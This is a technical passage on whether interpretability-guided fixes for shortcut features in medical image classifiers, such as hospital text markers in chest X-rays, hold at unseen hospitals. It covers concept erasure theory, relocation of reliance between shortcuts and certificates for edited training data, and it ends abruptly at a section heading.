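# Whether interpretability-guided fixes hold at unseen sites

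## Shortcuts, hospital sites and repairs aimed at a named feature

A medical image classifier takes a scan and returns the probability of a disease. Developers train it on thousands of labelled scans, and it can score well by using features that correlate with the label but have no bearing on the disease, which researchers call shortcuts. Developers often try to remove the shortcuts they find, but this does not guarantee that the model will work at a hospital that supplied no data, because patients, machines and practices differ between hospitals.

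Much of this research goes back to *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai in New York and 3,807 from an Indiana University network. Zech and colleagues trained one neural network on the NIH images, one on Mount Sinai's and one on both, and used the Indiana images only for testing. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Every score below comes from X-rays outside the training set.

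| Training hospital | Test: NIH | Test: Mount Sinai | Test: both pooled | Test: Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The outside score was significantly lower in three of the five comparisons between home and outside hospitals. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its scores are imprecise. For example, the 95% interval around its score of 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

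In the table, the network trained on both hospitals scored 0.733 among NIH patients and 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients, but 0.931 when both groups went into one test. The combined score was higher because pneumonia was much more common in Mount Sinai's X-rays (34.2%) than in NIH's (1.2%). About 91% of the pneumonia cases in the two collections therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH. In about 73% of random pairs of one case and one non-case, the case is from Mount Sinai and the non-case is from NIH. A rule that uses only the hospital gets all of those pairs right. It can only guess on the 25% of pairs that come from a single hospital, and gets half of them right, so it should score about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested this rule, without the images, and measured 0.861.

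The team trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right were a strong clue, but many other parts of the image also identified the source. On average, 36 of the 49 regions in the network's map of an image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

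To check whether prevalence was driving the result, the team built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. With 5% pneumonia at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 at Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the pooled test and 0.641 at Indiana. Making the hospital more predictive of pneumonia therefore raised the pooled score but lowered the score at Indiana.

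The study's networks worked on X-rays shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, and newer models have long replaced them, but the problem remains. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) took mammograms from three collections, cropped each to the breast, blanked out the background with its labels and markers, and preprocessed them all identically. A simple classifier on top of a network pre-trained on mammograms still identified each image's collection with an AUROC of 0.9998, although one collection consists of scanned film, which must have made the task easier. When the team added cancer cases from the two outside collections to the training data of a Canadian screening programme, the score on that programme's own patients fell from 0.737 to between 0.620 and 0.644.

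### A text marker as running example

Suppose a hospital's portable X-ray machine prints the word PORTABLE in the corner of every image. Staff use the machine for patients too ill to go to the radiology department, and those patients have pneumonia more often. A pneumonia model trained on this hospital's images can raise its score by using the word as a predictor.

The example is invented, but it closely resembles a real case. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The emergency department's machines came from a different manufacturer, and the archive held their images in inverted colours with distinctive text. The team noticed this only when they went through the images by hand. *MedQA-MM* (2026), an audit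 of medical image questions, still lists portable and view markers among the cues that correlate with severity or inpatient status.

The word PORTABLE is the shortcut, and the cloudy patch that pneumonia leaves in the lung is a core feature, meaning one relevant to the task itself. Both predict the label in the training data, so nothing there distinguishes them. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a toy network that told stars from moons by their position in the picture. It did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to guessing when the shapes moved. People decide which features should count for a given task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of the water behind a bird, which is a shortcut if the task is to classify the bird by its own features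 but relevant evidence if the task is to classify it by habitat.

A site is a hospital or other source of data, and an unseen site is one that supplied no data for the training or the repair. Moving a model to an unseen site causes a distribution shift, a difference between the data it was trained on and the data it is used on. Write $X$ for the image and $Y$ for the diagnosis. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) distinguishes covariate shift, where the distribution of images $P(X)$ changes but the distribution of diagnoses given the image, $P(Y \mid X)$, does not; label shift, where the disease becomes more or less common, so $P(Y)$ changes; and concept shift, where $P(Y \mid X)$ changes, so the same image calls for a different prediction. Covariate shift occurs, for example, when the new hospital's machines print nothing on the X-rays. If the hospital instead prints PORTABLE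 on every X-ray, whether or not the patient is sick, the word no longer helps predict the disease.

A model encodes the word if someone can tell from its internal activity whether the word was in the image. It relies on the word if its output changes when someone adds or erases only the word.

Researchers usually test whether a model encodes a feature by training a probe, a small classifier, on the model's internal activity. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) showed in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* that a probe proves little about whether the model relies on that feature. They froze a network that detects disease in chest X-rays and trained a new last layer on it to predict the patient's race. It reached an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.80, depending on the group. The same method gave 0.77 to 0.79 on a network trained only on everyday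 photographs, which cannot have learned to diagnose by race. Even a network with random weights gave 0.67 to 0.75. They concluded that a positive probe result is necessary but not sufficient to establish reliance.

Editing the input is the more direct test. In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) trained models to recognise the projection of a chest X-ray (the direction of the beam). A model trained on images with their printed text lost accuracy when the team removed the text from the test images. Models trained without text did well on test images with or without it.

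### The steps of a repair

A repair is any change meant to stop a model from using one named feature. It is interpretability-guided if developers examined the model's workings to find, locate or remove the feature.

Researchers first have to find the shortcut. A common tool is a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that most affected the output. If the corner with the word is highlighted in X-ray after X-ray, a radiologist will notice. DeGrave and colleagues used heatmaps, together with artificially altered images, on COVID-19 detectors. Heatmaps work less well for features that people cannot see. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) gives the example of race, which networks can predict from scans even though experts see no sign of it. Two shortcuts can also appear in the same images. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World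 Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) suspected that a model was picking up the noise pattern of one make of scanner, but that scanner's images also had an "R" in the corner, and they could not tell which of the two was responsible.

Next the developers need the feature in a form a computer can use. This might be an outline of the pixels that contain the word, a yes-or-no label for each X-ray, or a direction in the model's internal activity along which images with the word differ from images without it. The direction is the riskiest of these. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) argues that a classifier for one attribute will tend to use whatever correlates with it. Patients whose X-rays are marked PORTABLE are sicker on average, so a direction for the word is likely to also encode some information about how sick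 the patient is.

Then comes the removal, which can happen in four places:

- **The pixels.** Developers crop the word out, cover it or paint over it, before training or before use.
- **The training objective.** A second network tries to read the word from the model's internal activity, and the training rewards the model for detecting pneumonia while making that network fail. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) did this for the view position, front-to-back or back-to-front, and reported better predictions on X-rays from an outside hospital than ordinary training gave.
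- **The internal representation.** Developers leave the training alone and subtract the word's direction from the model's activity. Where the aim is that no predictor of a stated class can read the word afterwards, this is concept erasure.
- **The last layer.** Developers freeze the rest of the network and refit only the final weights, for instance on X-rays where the word and the disease no longer go together.

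Finally they test the model again, and which test makes sense depends on where they made the repair. If they refit only the last layer, the model still encodes the word because the earlier layers haven't changed. The repair would then look like a failure on a probe test, even if the output no longer depended on the word.

### Four ways to fail at a new hospital

The most obvious failure is incomplete removal. Selby and colleagues built a tool that finds and paints over text on chest X-rays, using data from 39 centres in seven countries. It removed all the text from 88.5% of images, left some in 2.3% and missed it altogether in 0.4%; the other 8.9% had no text. These are good results overall, but they don't show how the misses were distributed, and a hospital with an unusual typeface could account for most of them. Removal can also leave a trace that is as informative as the original feature.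 Technicians put the marker for a right knee on the right side, so a black box over the marker still shows which knee it is. *Determining the anatomical site in knee radiographs using deep learning* describes cropping the training images for that reason. If the feature to remove is the hospital's identity, text in the corner is only one of many parts of the image that can reveal it.

A repair can also remove a model's dependence on the targeted feature but increase its dependence on another, which is relocation. With PORTABLE gone, the model may rely on the monitoring leads across a bedridden patient's chest. Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023) measured a case close to this in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*. They trained a network on American and British mammograms from which they had erased everything but the printed view markers, and it still detected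 cancer at the American site with an AUROC of 0.691. When they removed the markers and trained again on whole breasts, they found the same pattern as in the pneumonia study, with an AUROC of 0.945 on the pooled test but 0.838 and 0.892 on the two countries separately. Sampling cancers equally from both countries raised the separate scores to 0.861 and 0.918. They then still had to address the type of exam, and a bias between scanner models remained at the end.

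Strictly, this is a problem of coverage, meaning that the repair addresses only some of the shortcuts the model uses. The comparison by country began with a model that had never seen the markers, so dependence on the country may have been just as strong with the markers present. Showing that reliance shifted from one shortcut to another requires measuring reliance on the second before and after removing the first.

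The third danger is that a repair damages core features. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) calls this "collateral damage". It found that subtracting an artefact's direction from every image made predictions worse on images without the artefact, and it proposed applying the correction only when a condition for it holds. Pixel repairs can also do harm. In 0.47% of X-rays, the text remover of Selby and colleagues misidentified jewellery or metal on clothing as text and painted over part of the lungs.

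The last failure can occur even when the repair itself has no flaw, because the feature's relation to the disease, or to other features, is different at the new site. In the American training data of Tsue and colleagues, cancer was about twice as common in images without view markers as in images with them (2.6% against 1.2%), but in the British data it was slightly less common in images without them (17.7% against 20.4%). A correction that lowers the score of unmarked images would therefore help in one country and hurt in the other. Labels can also differ between sites. For Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility, a looser standard than the one used for the other two hospitals, and removing a shortcut will not correct for that difference.

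### What a lower score leaves open

If the repaired pneumonia model scores 0.85 at its own hospital and 0.78 at a new one, the gap could come from any of the four failures or from causes unrelated to the repair.

The home score may have been too high. In the pneumonia study, the score fell from 0.931 to 0.815, but 0.815 is still higher than the same network scored at either of its own hospitals separately. Most of the fall came from pooling those hospitals in the home test, which let the network raise its score by recognizing the hospital. The mix of patients also affects results. Glocker and colleagues found that error rates for the label "no finding" differed between racial groups. When they resampled the test patients to balance race, age and the frequency of disease, most of the difference disappeared, but the model was still worse for Black patients on fluid around the lungs.

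Statistical methods can divide a fall in performance among kinds of shift, and *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) proposes one because different shifts need different remedies. The main cause varies with the data. For tumour detection in tissue slides from five hospitals, *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) attributed most of the loss to changed images, while *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites a broad comparison in which the main cause was a changed relation between features and label. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), correcting for changed prevalence can badly degrade a model when the images have changed instead. Even a correct division does not identify the specific failure, because a loss attributed to changed images could come from leftover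 text in a new typeface, reliance on another scanner's noise, or a weakened ability to recognise pneumonia.

Separating these takes more direct measurements. The developers would have to run the unrepaired model at the new hospital too, because they can't tell from the gap alone what the repair did. They would also have to add and erase the word on X-rays from that hospital, do the same for other suspected shortcuts with both models, compare the models on X-rays that never had the word, and count how often the word and the disease occur together.

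A high score at the new hospital needs the same checks. Doctors everywhere treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues that a network for detecting collapsed lungs scored 0.940 on X-rays with a drain and 0.770 on those without. Zech and colleagues warned that a model that relies on the drain may do well at many hospitals and still miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has just arrived at the emergency department and has no drain yet.

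## What theory says about removing a feature and about reliance moving to another

Research on concept erasure derives the exact mathematical condition under which a simple predictor can no longer recover a feature from a model's representations. Research on partial repairs derives the condition under which removing one shortcut makes errors from another more frequent. Both results rest on simplifying assumptions, which matter most when a model moves to a new hospital.

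### When a linear predictor can no longer read the word

A network turns each X-ray into a list of numbers, called its representation $x$, and computes the diagnosis from $x$. The variable $Z$ is 1 if the X-ray contains the word PORTABLE and −1 if it does not. A linear predictor of the word multiplies each number in $x$ by a weight and adds the results. A constant predictor gives the same answer for every X-ray, such as the overall frequency of the word.

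Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, call a concept linearly guarded if no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor under any convex loss, including the usual training losses. They proved that a concept is linearly guarded exactly when its groups, here the X-rays with the word and those without it, have the same average representation.

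One half of the proof uses the fact that, under a convex loss, a predictor's average loss on a group is at least the loss of its average prediction. A linear predictor's average prediction is its prediction for the group's average representation. If both groups have the same average representation, the average prediction is therefore the same for both, and always predicting that value does at least as well. The other half shows that if the averages differ, a linear predictor with a small weight along the difference has a lower standard log loss than any constant prediction.

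If a share $p$ of the X-rays contains the word and the two averages differ by $\Delta$, the covariance between $x$ and $Z$ is $c = 2p(1-p)\Delta$, which is zero exactly when the averages are equal. An eraser that multiplies the representation by a matrix $A$ turns this covariance into $Ac$, so it works exactly when $Ac = 0$.

Many matrices meet that condition, including one that sets everything to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the eraser that changes the representations least, measured by mean squared distance:

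$$r(x) = x - W^{+}PW(x-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average representation. $W$ whitens the data, meaning that it rescales them until every direction has variance one and no two directions correlate. $P$ keeps only the part that lies along the whitened covariance $Wc$, and $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. The formula thus isolates the part of the representation that varies with the word and subtracts it. For a yes-or-no concept, and a representation whose covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has an inverse, it simplifies to

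$$r(x) = x - \frac{c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}c}\,c$$

so the eraser removes a single direction.

Belrose and colleagues tried this on short biographies represented with BERT, an early language model. After they erased gender, logistic regression could predict it no better than guessing, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier identified the right profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when the team refitted the classifier on the erased representations. The guarantee concerns averages over all biographies, while the gap compares men and women within one profession, so a refitted classifier can restore much of the gap without violating the guarantee.

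### What the eraser leaves at a new hospital

The covariance $c$ comes from a particular set of images, and the guarantee holds for that set. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) erased attributes such as high cheekbones from four image networks' representations of celebrity photographs. A linear probe scored an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the photographs used to fit the eraser. On photographs of other people, it averaged 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the network. The excess over 0.5 comes from estimating $c$ on a finite sample, and more data would shrink it.

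A new hospital adds an error that more data from the old one cannot reduce. The following calculation extends the published formula by one step. Let $c'$ be the covariance between the representation and the word at the new hospital. The eraser is still $A$, so the covariance left after erasure is $Ac'$. Since $A$ deletes only the direction of $c$, $Ac'$ is zero only if $c'$ points along that direction.

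Suppose a representation has two uncorrelated coordinates, each with variance one, and their covariance with the word at the training hospital is $(0.5, 0)$. Whitening changes nothing here, so LEACE deletes the first coordinate by setting it to its average for every X-ray. If the covariance at the new hospital is $(0.4, 0.3)$, the same eraser leaves $(0, 0.3)$.

Suppose that half of the new hospital's X-rays contain the word, that the coordinates there also have variance one and are uncorrelated, and that they are normally distributed within each group, with the same spread for X-rays with the word as for those without it. The best linear predictor could then identify the word with an AUROC of about 0.79 before the erasure and 0.67 after it. The effect on the diagnosis depends on the rest of the model. If the later weights on the second coordinate are zero, the model encodes the word without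 relying on it. If the diagnosis gives that coordinate a weight of $w$, the coordinate raises the average score of X-rays with the word by $0.6w$ relative to the others.

A change in how common the word is does no harm by itself, because it makes $c$ longer or shorter without turning it. A change in the relation between the word and the disease is more serious. Suppose that the word shifts the representation by $\delta$ and pneumonia shifts it by $m$. The difference between the two averages is then

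$$\Delta = \delta + \beta m$$

where $\beta$ is the pneumonia rate among X-rays with the word minus the rate among those without it. (He and colleagues derive a more general version of this decomposition.) An eraser that developers fit at one hospital therefore removes a blend of the word and the disease. At a hospital with a different $\beta$ the blend is different, and part of it survives unless $\delta$ and $m$ happen to be parallel.

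A similar mismatch can arise inside a single network, because erasing a concept at one layer changes the inputs to every later layer. Erasers fitted on the unedited network may therefore fail when they all run together. Belrose and colleagues fitted theirs in layer order, each on the output of the layers already edited, and removed linear information about parts of speech from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, whereas erasing random directions left it at 0.69.

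### What nonlinear predictors can still read

Two groups can have equal averages and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose one coordinate is 0 for every X-ray without the word, and 1 or −1 equally often for X-rays with it. Both groups average 0, so a linear predictor learns nothing from the coordinate, but the coordinate's square always shows whether the word is present.

Nonlinear classifiers can still recover much of the erased information from real representations. In the celebrity photographs, a small neural network recovered the erased attributes with an average AUROC of 0.863 to 0.903, while the linear probe was close to chance. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) ran a similar test on biographies in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*. A small network identified the person's gender in 99.4% of cases before LEACE and 98.6% after it.

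How much this matters depends on where in the model the erasure happens. If only a linear last layer follows, the diagnosis score is a linear function of the erased representation, and the guarantee covers the score's average on the fitting data. If the erasure happens earlier, the layers that follow are nonlinear and may be able to use what remains.

One response is to map the representation into a much larger set of features, such as products of coordinates, and apply linear erasure there. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this stops predictors that are linear in the new features, but not those that combine the new features nonlinearly. Their method trains a series of networks to reduce a general measure of statistical dependence between the representation and the concept, while keeping the task information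 visible. They report that it withstands nonlinear predictors, and that it loses less task accuracy on the representations of more capable language models, which separate concepts better. Belrose and colleagues, however, conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear predictor without damaging the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives a ceiling on what can survive if no predictor of any kind can read the concept. It assumes a finite number of possible representations, none of which occurs both with and without the concept. Write $x'$ for the erased representation, $I$ for mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another, in bits) and $H$ for entropy (how uncertain a quantity is). Perfect erasure means $I(x';Z) = 0$, and it implies

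$$I(x';x) \le H(x \mid Z)$$

The erased representation can retain at most the information that $x$ holds beyond the concept itself.

For example, suppose four representations are equally likely, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ occur without the word and $x_3$ and $x_4$ occur with it. Together they hold two bits, one of which reveals whether the word is present. An eraser can keep the maximum of one bit by sending $x_1$ and $x_3$ to one output and $x_2$ and $x_4$ to another. This works because the probabilities in the two groups match. When they do not match, the paper's method can still erase the concept perfectly, but it has to add randomness, which loses more information.

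The ceiling treats all information alike. Pairing $x_1$ with $x_4$ would also reach it, even if that merged healthy lungs with pneumonia. The method also requires knowing the probabilities, which can change between hospitals. If X-rays with the word produced $x_3$ 80% of the time at a new hospital instead of 50%, the output would again reveal roughly 0.07 bits of information about the word.

### The cost to the task

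Linear erasure conflicts with the task of recognising pneumonia whenever the word and the disease tend to occur together.

Suppose that 60% of X-rays with the word show pneumonia, compared with 20% of those without it. An ideal score of 1 for every sick patient and 0 for every healthy one is not biased by the word, but it averages 0.6 in the first group and 0.2 in the second. Linear guardedness requires these averages to be equal. To meet that requirement and keep sick and healthy patients one point apart in both groups, the score must be 0.4 lower for X-rays with the word than for X-rays without it when the diagnosis is the same. He and colleagues proved more generally that when the task and concept are associated, a linear score that satisfies linear guardedness and still carries information about the task must differ, on average, between X-rays with and without the word for patients with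 the same diagnosis.

The offset becomes a new bias when the association changes. At a hospital where the word is unrelated to pneumonia, the same score would be 0.4 lower on average for marked patients, with no difference in disease to balance it.

On the celebrity photographs, the conflict usually reduced performance only slightly. It lowered the AUROC of a linear task classifier by 0.011 to 0.014 on average, and by 0.031 to 0.039 in the third of cases where task and concept were most strongly associated. He and colleagues found a much larger loss for collapsed lungs and chest tubes, which are more strongly associated with each other.

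*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) proposes a variant of LEACE that also keeps the covariance between the representation and the task label unchanged. This does not avoid the conflict, because the averages over all patients still have to be equal. The paper notes that, for a yes-or-no concept, a linear classifier makes the same predictions after LEACE or the variant if developers retrain it fully and without regularisation (a penalty on large weights).

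Their alternative is to erase only the differences within each diagnosis, comparing sick patients with sick patients and healthy with healthy. In the simple model above, where the word adds $\delta$ and the disease adds $m$, this removes only $\delta$, whatever the value of $\beta$. The repair would therefore survive a change in the relation between the word and pneumonia, but a new typeface could still undo it by changing $\delta$. He and colleagues tested the method only on new data from the same collections. On the photographs, it reduced the harm mainly where the association was strong, and the overall improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

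Erasure that also blocks nonlinear predictors costs more. Saillenfest and Lemberger first apply LEACE and then search for a smaller set of dimensions in which the two groups have nearly the same distribution. The fewer dimensions they keep, the harder it becomes to read the concept. For the biographies, they obtained these results with small neural networks as predictors:

| Erasure | Dimensions kept | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy |
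|---|---|---|---|
| None | 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE | 767 | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| LEACE plus their method | 350 | 67.4% | 72.7% |
| LEACE plus their method | 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEACE plus their method | 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Guessing | – | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Gender and occupation are associated in these biographies. The researchers also used a collection of tweets in which the dialect they wanted to erase was equally common among happy and sad messages. FaRM, an earlier nonlinear method, lowered occupation accuracy by 24.4 percentage points on the biographies but lowered sentiment accuracy by only 1.9 points on the tweets. This fits the idea that the association causes the loss of accuracy, though the two collections also differ in other ways.

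### How removing one shortcut exposes another

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyzes what happens when a repair leaves some shortcuts in place, using a model simple enough to solve exactly. A patient is equally likely to be sick or healthy. The image has one core feature and several shortcuts, each of which points to the correct diagnosis or to the wrong one. Given the diagnosis, the features are independent of one another, and the classifier is linear. To remove a shortcut, the developers edit every training image so that the shortcut appears at random, for instance by printing or erasing the word based on a coin toss, and then train on the edited images.

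With unlimited data, logistic regression weighs each feature by how reliable it is. If a feature points to the correct diagnosis with probability $u$, its salience is

$$s = \ln\frac{u}{1-u}$$

The feature adds $s$ to the evidence for the correct diagnosis when it agrees with that diagnosis and subtracts $s$ when it disagrees. A shortcut that appears at random agrees half the time, so its salience is 0.

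Alavi then considers groups of patients whose core feature is correct but whose shortcuts may be misleading. A group's margin is the salience of the core feature, plus the saliences of the remaining shortcuts that agree with the diagnosis, minus the saliences of those that disagree. The model classifies the group correctly exactly when the margin is above zero.

Suppose that the cloudy patch in the lung is right 82% of the time (salience 1.52), and that the word PORTABLE and the monitoring leads on the patient's chest are each right 88% of the time (1.99 each). The margins are:

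| Group | Nothing removed | Word removed | Word and leads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts agree | 5.50 | 3.51 | 1.52 |
| Only the word misleads | 1.52 | 3.51 | 1.52 |
| Only the leads mislead | 1.52 | −0.48 | 1.52 |
| Both mislead | −2.47 | −0.48 | 1.52 |

Suppose a patient with pneumonia has an X-ray that contains the word but shows no leads. Before the repair, the word offsets the misleading absence of leads, so the model uses the patch to classify the case correctly. Once the developers remove the word, the absence of leads outweighs the patch and the model misses the pneumonia. The same repair raises the worst group's margin from −2.47 to −0.48. If the developers remove both shortcuts, the model classifies every group correctly.

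Alavi proved that both effects are general. The worst group's margin is the core salience minus the total salience of the remaining shortcuts, so each removal raises the margin and worst-group accuracy never falls. A group changes from correct to incorrect exactly when the removed shortcut agreed with the group's diagnosis and the group's old margin was positive but no larger than the shortcut's salience. Researchers call this the Whac-a-Mole effect. In simulations of the linear model, 98.4% of the predicted losses occurred. When only half of the training images were edited versions, the removed shortcuts kept some weight and 35% of the predicted losses occurred. Alavi's image networks also mostly changed in the predicted directions.

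The model classifies all groups correctly once the core salience exceeds the total salience of the remaining shortcuts, so a fix does not always have to remove every shortcut. Removing the most salient shortcuts first reaches that point in the fewest steps. If the patch were right 90% of the time, its salience would be 2.20, and removing either the word or the leads would be enough.

The same rule gives the accuracy at whole hospitals. The next table is a calculation from the worked example, with the patch right 82% of the time everywhere:

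| Hospital | Nothing removed | Word removed | Word and leads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 94.8% | 88% | 82% |
| Word uninformative, leads as before | 85% | 88% | 82% |
| Word and leads uninformative | 66% | 50% | 82% |

With only the word removed, the leads always outweigh the patch, so the model diagnoses every patient by the leads. This helps at a hospital where only the word has stopped predicting the diagnosis. At a hospital where the leads have stopped predicting it too, the model does no better than chance and worse than the original, even though its worst-group margin is higher. Removing both the word and the leads gives the best result there but the lowest accuracy at the training hospital.

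In this example, the salience of the leads is 1.99 both before and after the repair. The errors depend more on the leads because nothing cancels them any longer, which meets the definition of relocation although the leads gain no weight. The independence assumption rules out an actual transfer of weight. If the word and the leads always appeared together, a classifier with a slight penalty on large weights would split the weight between them, at about 1.0 each. Randomising the word would then raise the weight of the leads to 1.99. Monitoring leads and portable machines do tend to be used on the same bedridden patients, so hospitals may be closer to this case than to Alavi's.

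Alavi obtained the same rule for a second setting. In it, the core feature and the remaining shortcuts each predict the correct label in every training image, and training continues until the classifier separates the two classes as widely as possible. A feature's salience is then the square of its magnitude in the input, so a large, bold word can count for more than a faint patch, even if the patch alone would be enough for a perfect score.

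In this setting, one shortcut can mask the model's reliance on another if a test checks only whether the diagnosis changes. Suppose the core feature has a salience of 1 and two shortcuts have saliences of 0.8 each. An ordinary training image then has a margin of 2.6. Reversing one shortcut lowers the margin to 1.0 and leaves the diagnosis unchanged, so a developer who changes only the word and checks only the diagnosis would conclude that the model does not rely on the word. Reversing both shortcuts lowers the margin to −0.6 and makes the diagnosis wrong. Alavi's procedure therefore measures how far each edit moves the score, which in the linear model finds the shortcuts in order of salience.

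### Why training data alone cannot identify the shortcut

All of this assumes that the developers know which feature is the core one. Alavi gives a short proof that they cannot learn this from a single training distribution. Suppose that the patch and the word both predict the diagnosis. If the patch is the core feature, a patient with the patch but not the word is sick, and a patient with the word but not the patch is healthy. If the word is the core feature, these diagnoses are reversed. Both possibilities can fit the same training data.

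For each kind of X-ray on which the two accounts conflict, a classifier gives a single answer, which is right under exactly one account. Its accuracies on these cases under the two accounts therefore add up to 1, so one of them is at most one half. No training method can avoid this with the same unlabelled data. The developers need other information, such as a radiologist's knowledge of what pneumonia looks like, labels for the suspected shortcut, or data from a hospital where the relation is different. A heatmap can show that the model uses the word, but not whether the word will predict the disease at another hospital.

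### Faulty edits and what a certificate can cover

Developers increasingly use generative models to edit the training images, and a second model, the validator, to check that each edit left the core feature unchanged. Suppose the editing model removes the word but also paints over the patch, and the validator accepts the result. The training data then include a healthy-looking lung labeled "pneumonia".

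In the logistic setting, such mistakes make the core feature look less reliable. If the core is right with probability $p$ and the remaining shortcuts have total salience $R$, every group stays correct only while the share of faulty edits among the accepted ones is below

$$\delta^{*} = \frac{p - \sigma(R)}{2p-1}, \qquad \sigma(R) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-R}}$$

If a patch is right 90% of the time and the leads are right 88% of the time, the tolerance is 2.5% when the leads remain and 50% when the developers remove them as well. The tolerance shrinks when one diagnosis is rare. If the developers remove every shortcut and the core feature is almost perfectly reliable, the tolerance is about equal to the share of the rarer diagnosis, or about 5% if one X-ray in twenty shows pneumonia.

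When the training data otherwise contain no errors and the classifier has to fit every example, a single faulty edit can make it rely more on a remaining shortcut than on the core feature. For example, suppose the leads remain in the images and have always agreed with the diagnosis. If a faulty edit produces an image with a clear lung and leads but the label "pneumonia", the classifier can fit it only by giving the leads more weight than the lung. It will then diagnose pneumonia in a healthy patient with leads. Alavi proved that, if the data also contain a correct edit with the opposite pattern of removed shortcuts, the classifier that separates the classes by the widest margin ignores the core feature altogether. In a simulation with 1,000 training points, one faulty edit brought worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. Adding one genuine patient whose leads disagree with the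 diagnosis restores some weight to the core feature, and regularisation restores some tolerance of faulty edits.

For models of any kind, Alavi offers a certificate, an upper limit on the error rate that holds with a chosen probability. The developers measure the error rate $\hat e$ on ordinary labelled images. For each type of edit $t$, they measure how often accepted edits change the diagnosis, $\hat\Gamma_t$. They also have people or a trusted method audit a sample of accepted edits, which gives an upper limit $\bar\delta_t$ on the share of faulty ones. The certificate is

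$$\text{error} \le \hat e + \varepsilon + \max_t \frac{\hat\Gamma_t + \varepsilon_t}{1-\bar\delta_t}$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon_t$ allow for sampling error. Suppose there is one type of edit, with 5,000 images for each of the first two measurements. At 95% confidence both allowances are about 2 percentage points. If the model errs on 10% of ordinary images, changes its diagnosis on 3% of edits, and the audit puts faulty edits at no more than 6%, the certificate limits the error to 17.4%.

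The limit applies to the original images, correctly edited ones, and any mixture of the two. It does not apply to images that combine several edits, to shortcuts that none of the edits change, or to groups in which a shortcut is systematically reversed. The audit must contain no labelling errors, and the developers need data that they did not use to find the shortcuts or train the model.

The certificate also requires that the valid edits that pass the validator come from a representative set of patients. If the validator accepted edits only for patients the model already misdiagnoses, and the edits never changed the diagnosis, the true error on edited images would be 100% while the certificate stayed near the ordinary error rate. For the pneumonia model, a valid certificate would cover a hospital that has the same patients and scanners and prints PORTABLE at random, but not one with a different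 scanner.

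## Experiments with shortcuts planted in images

Relocation is hard to measure with hospital data because nobody has a full list of the shortcuts. Researchers therefore build image collections and plant the shortcuts themselves. They choose how often each shortcut agrees with the label during training, and they can make test images in which a chosen shortcut indicates the wrong label and everything else stays the same.

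### UrbanCars

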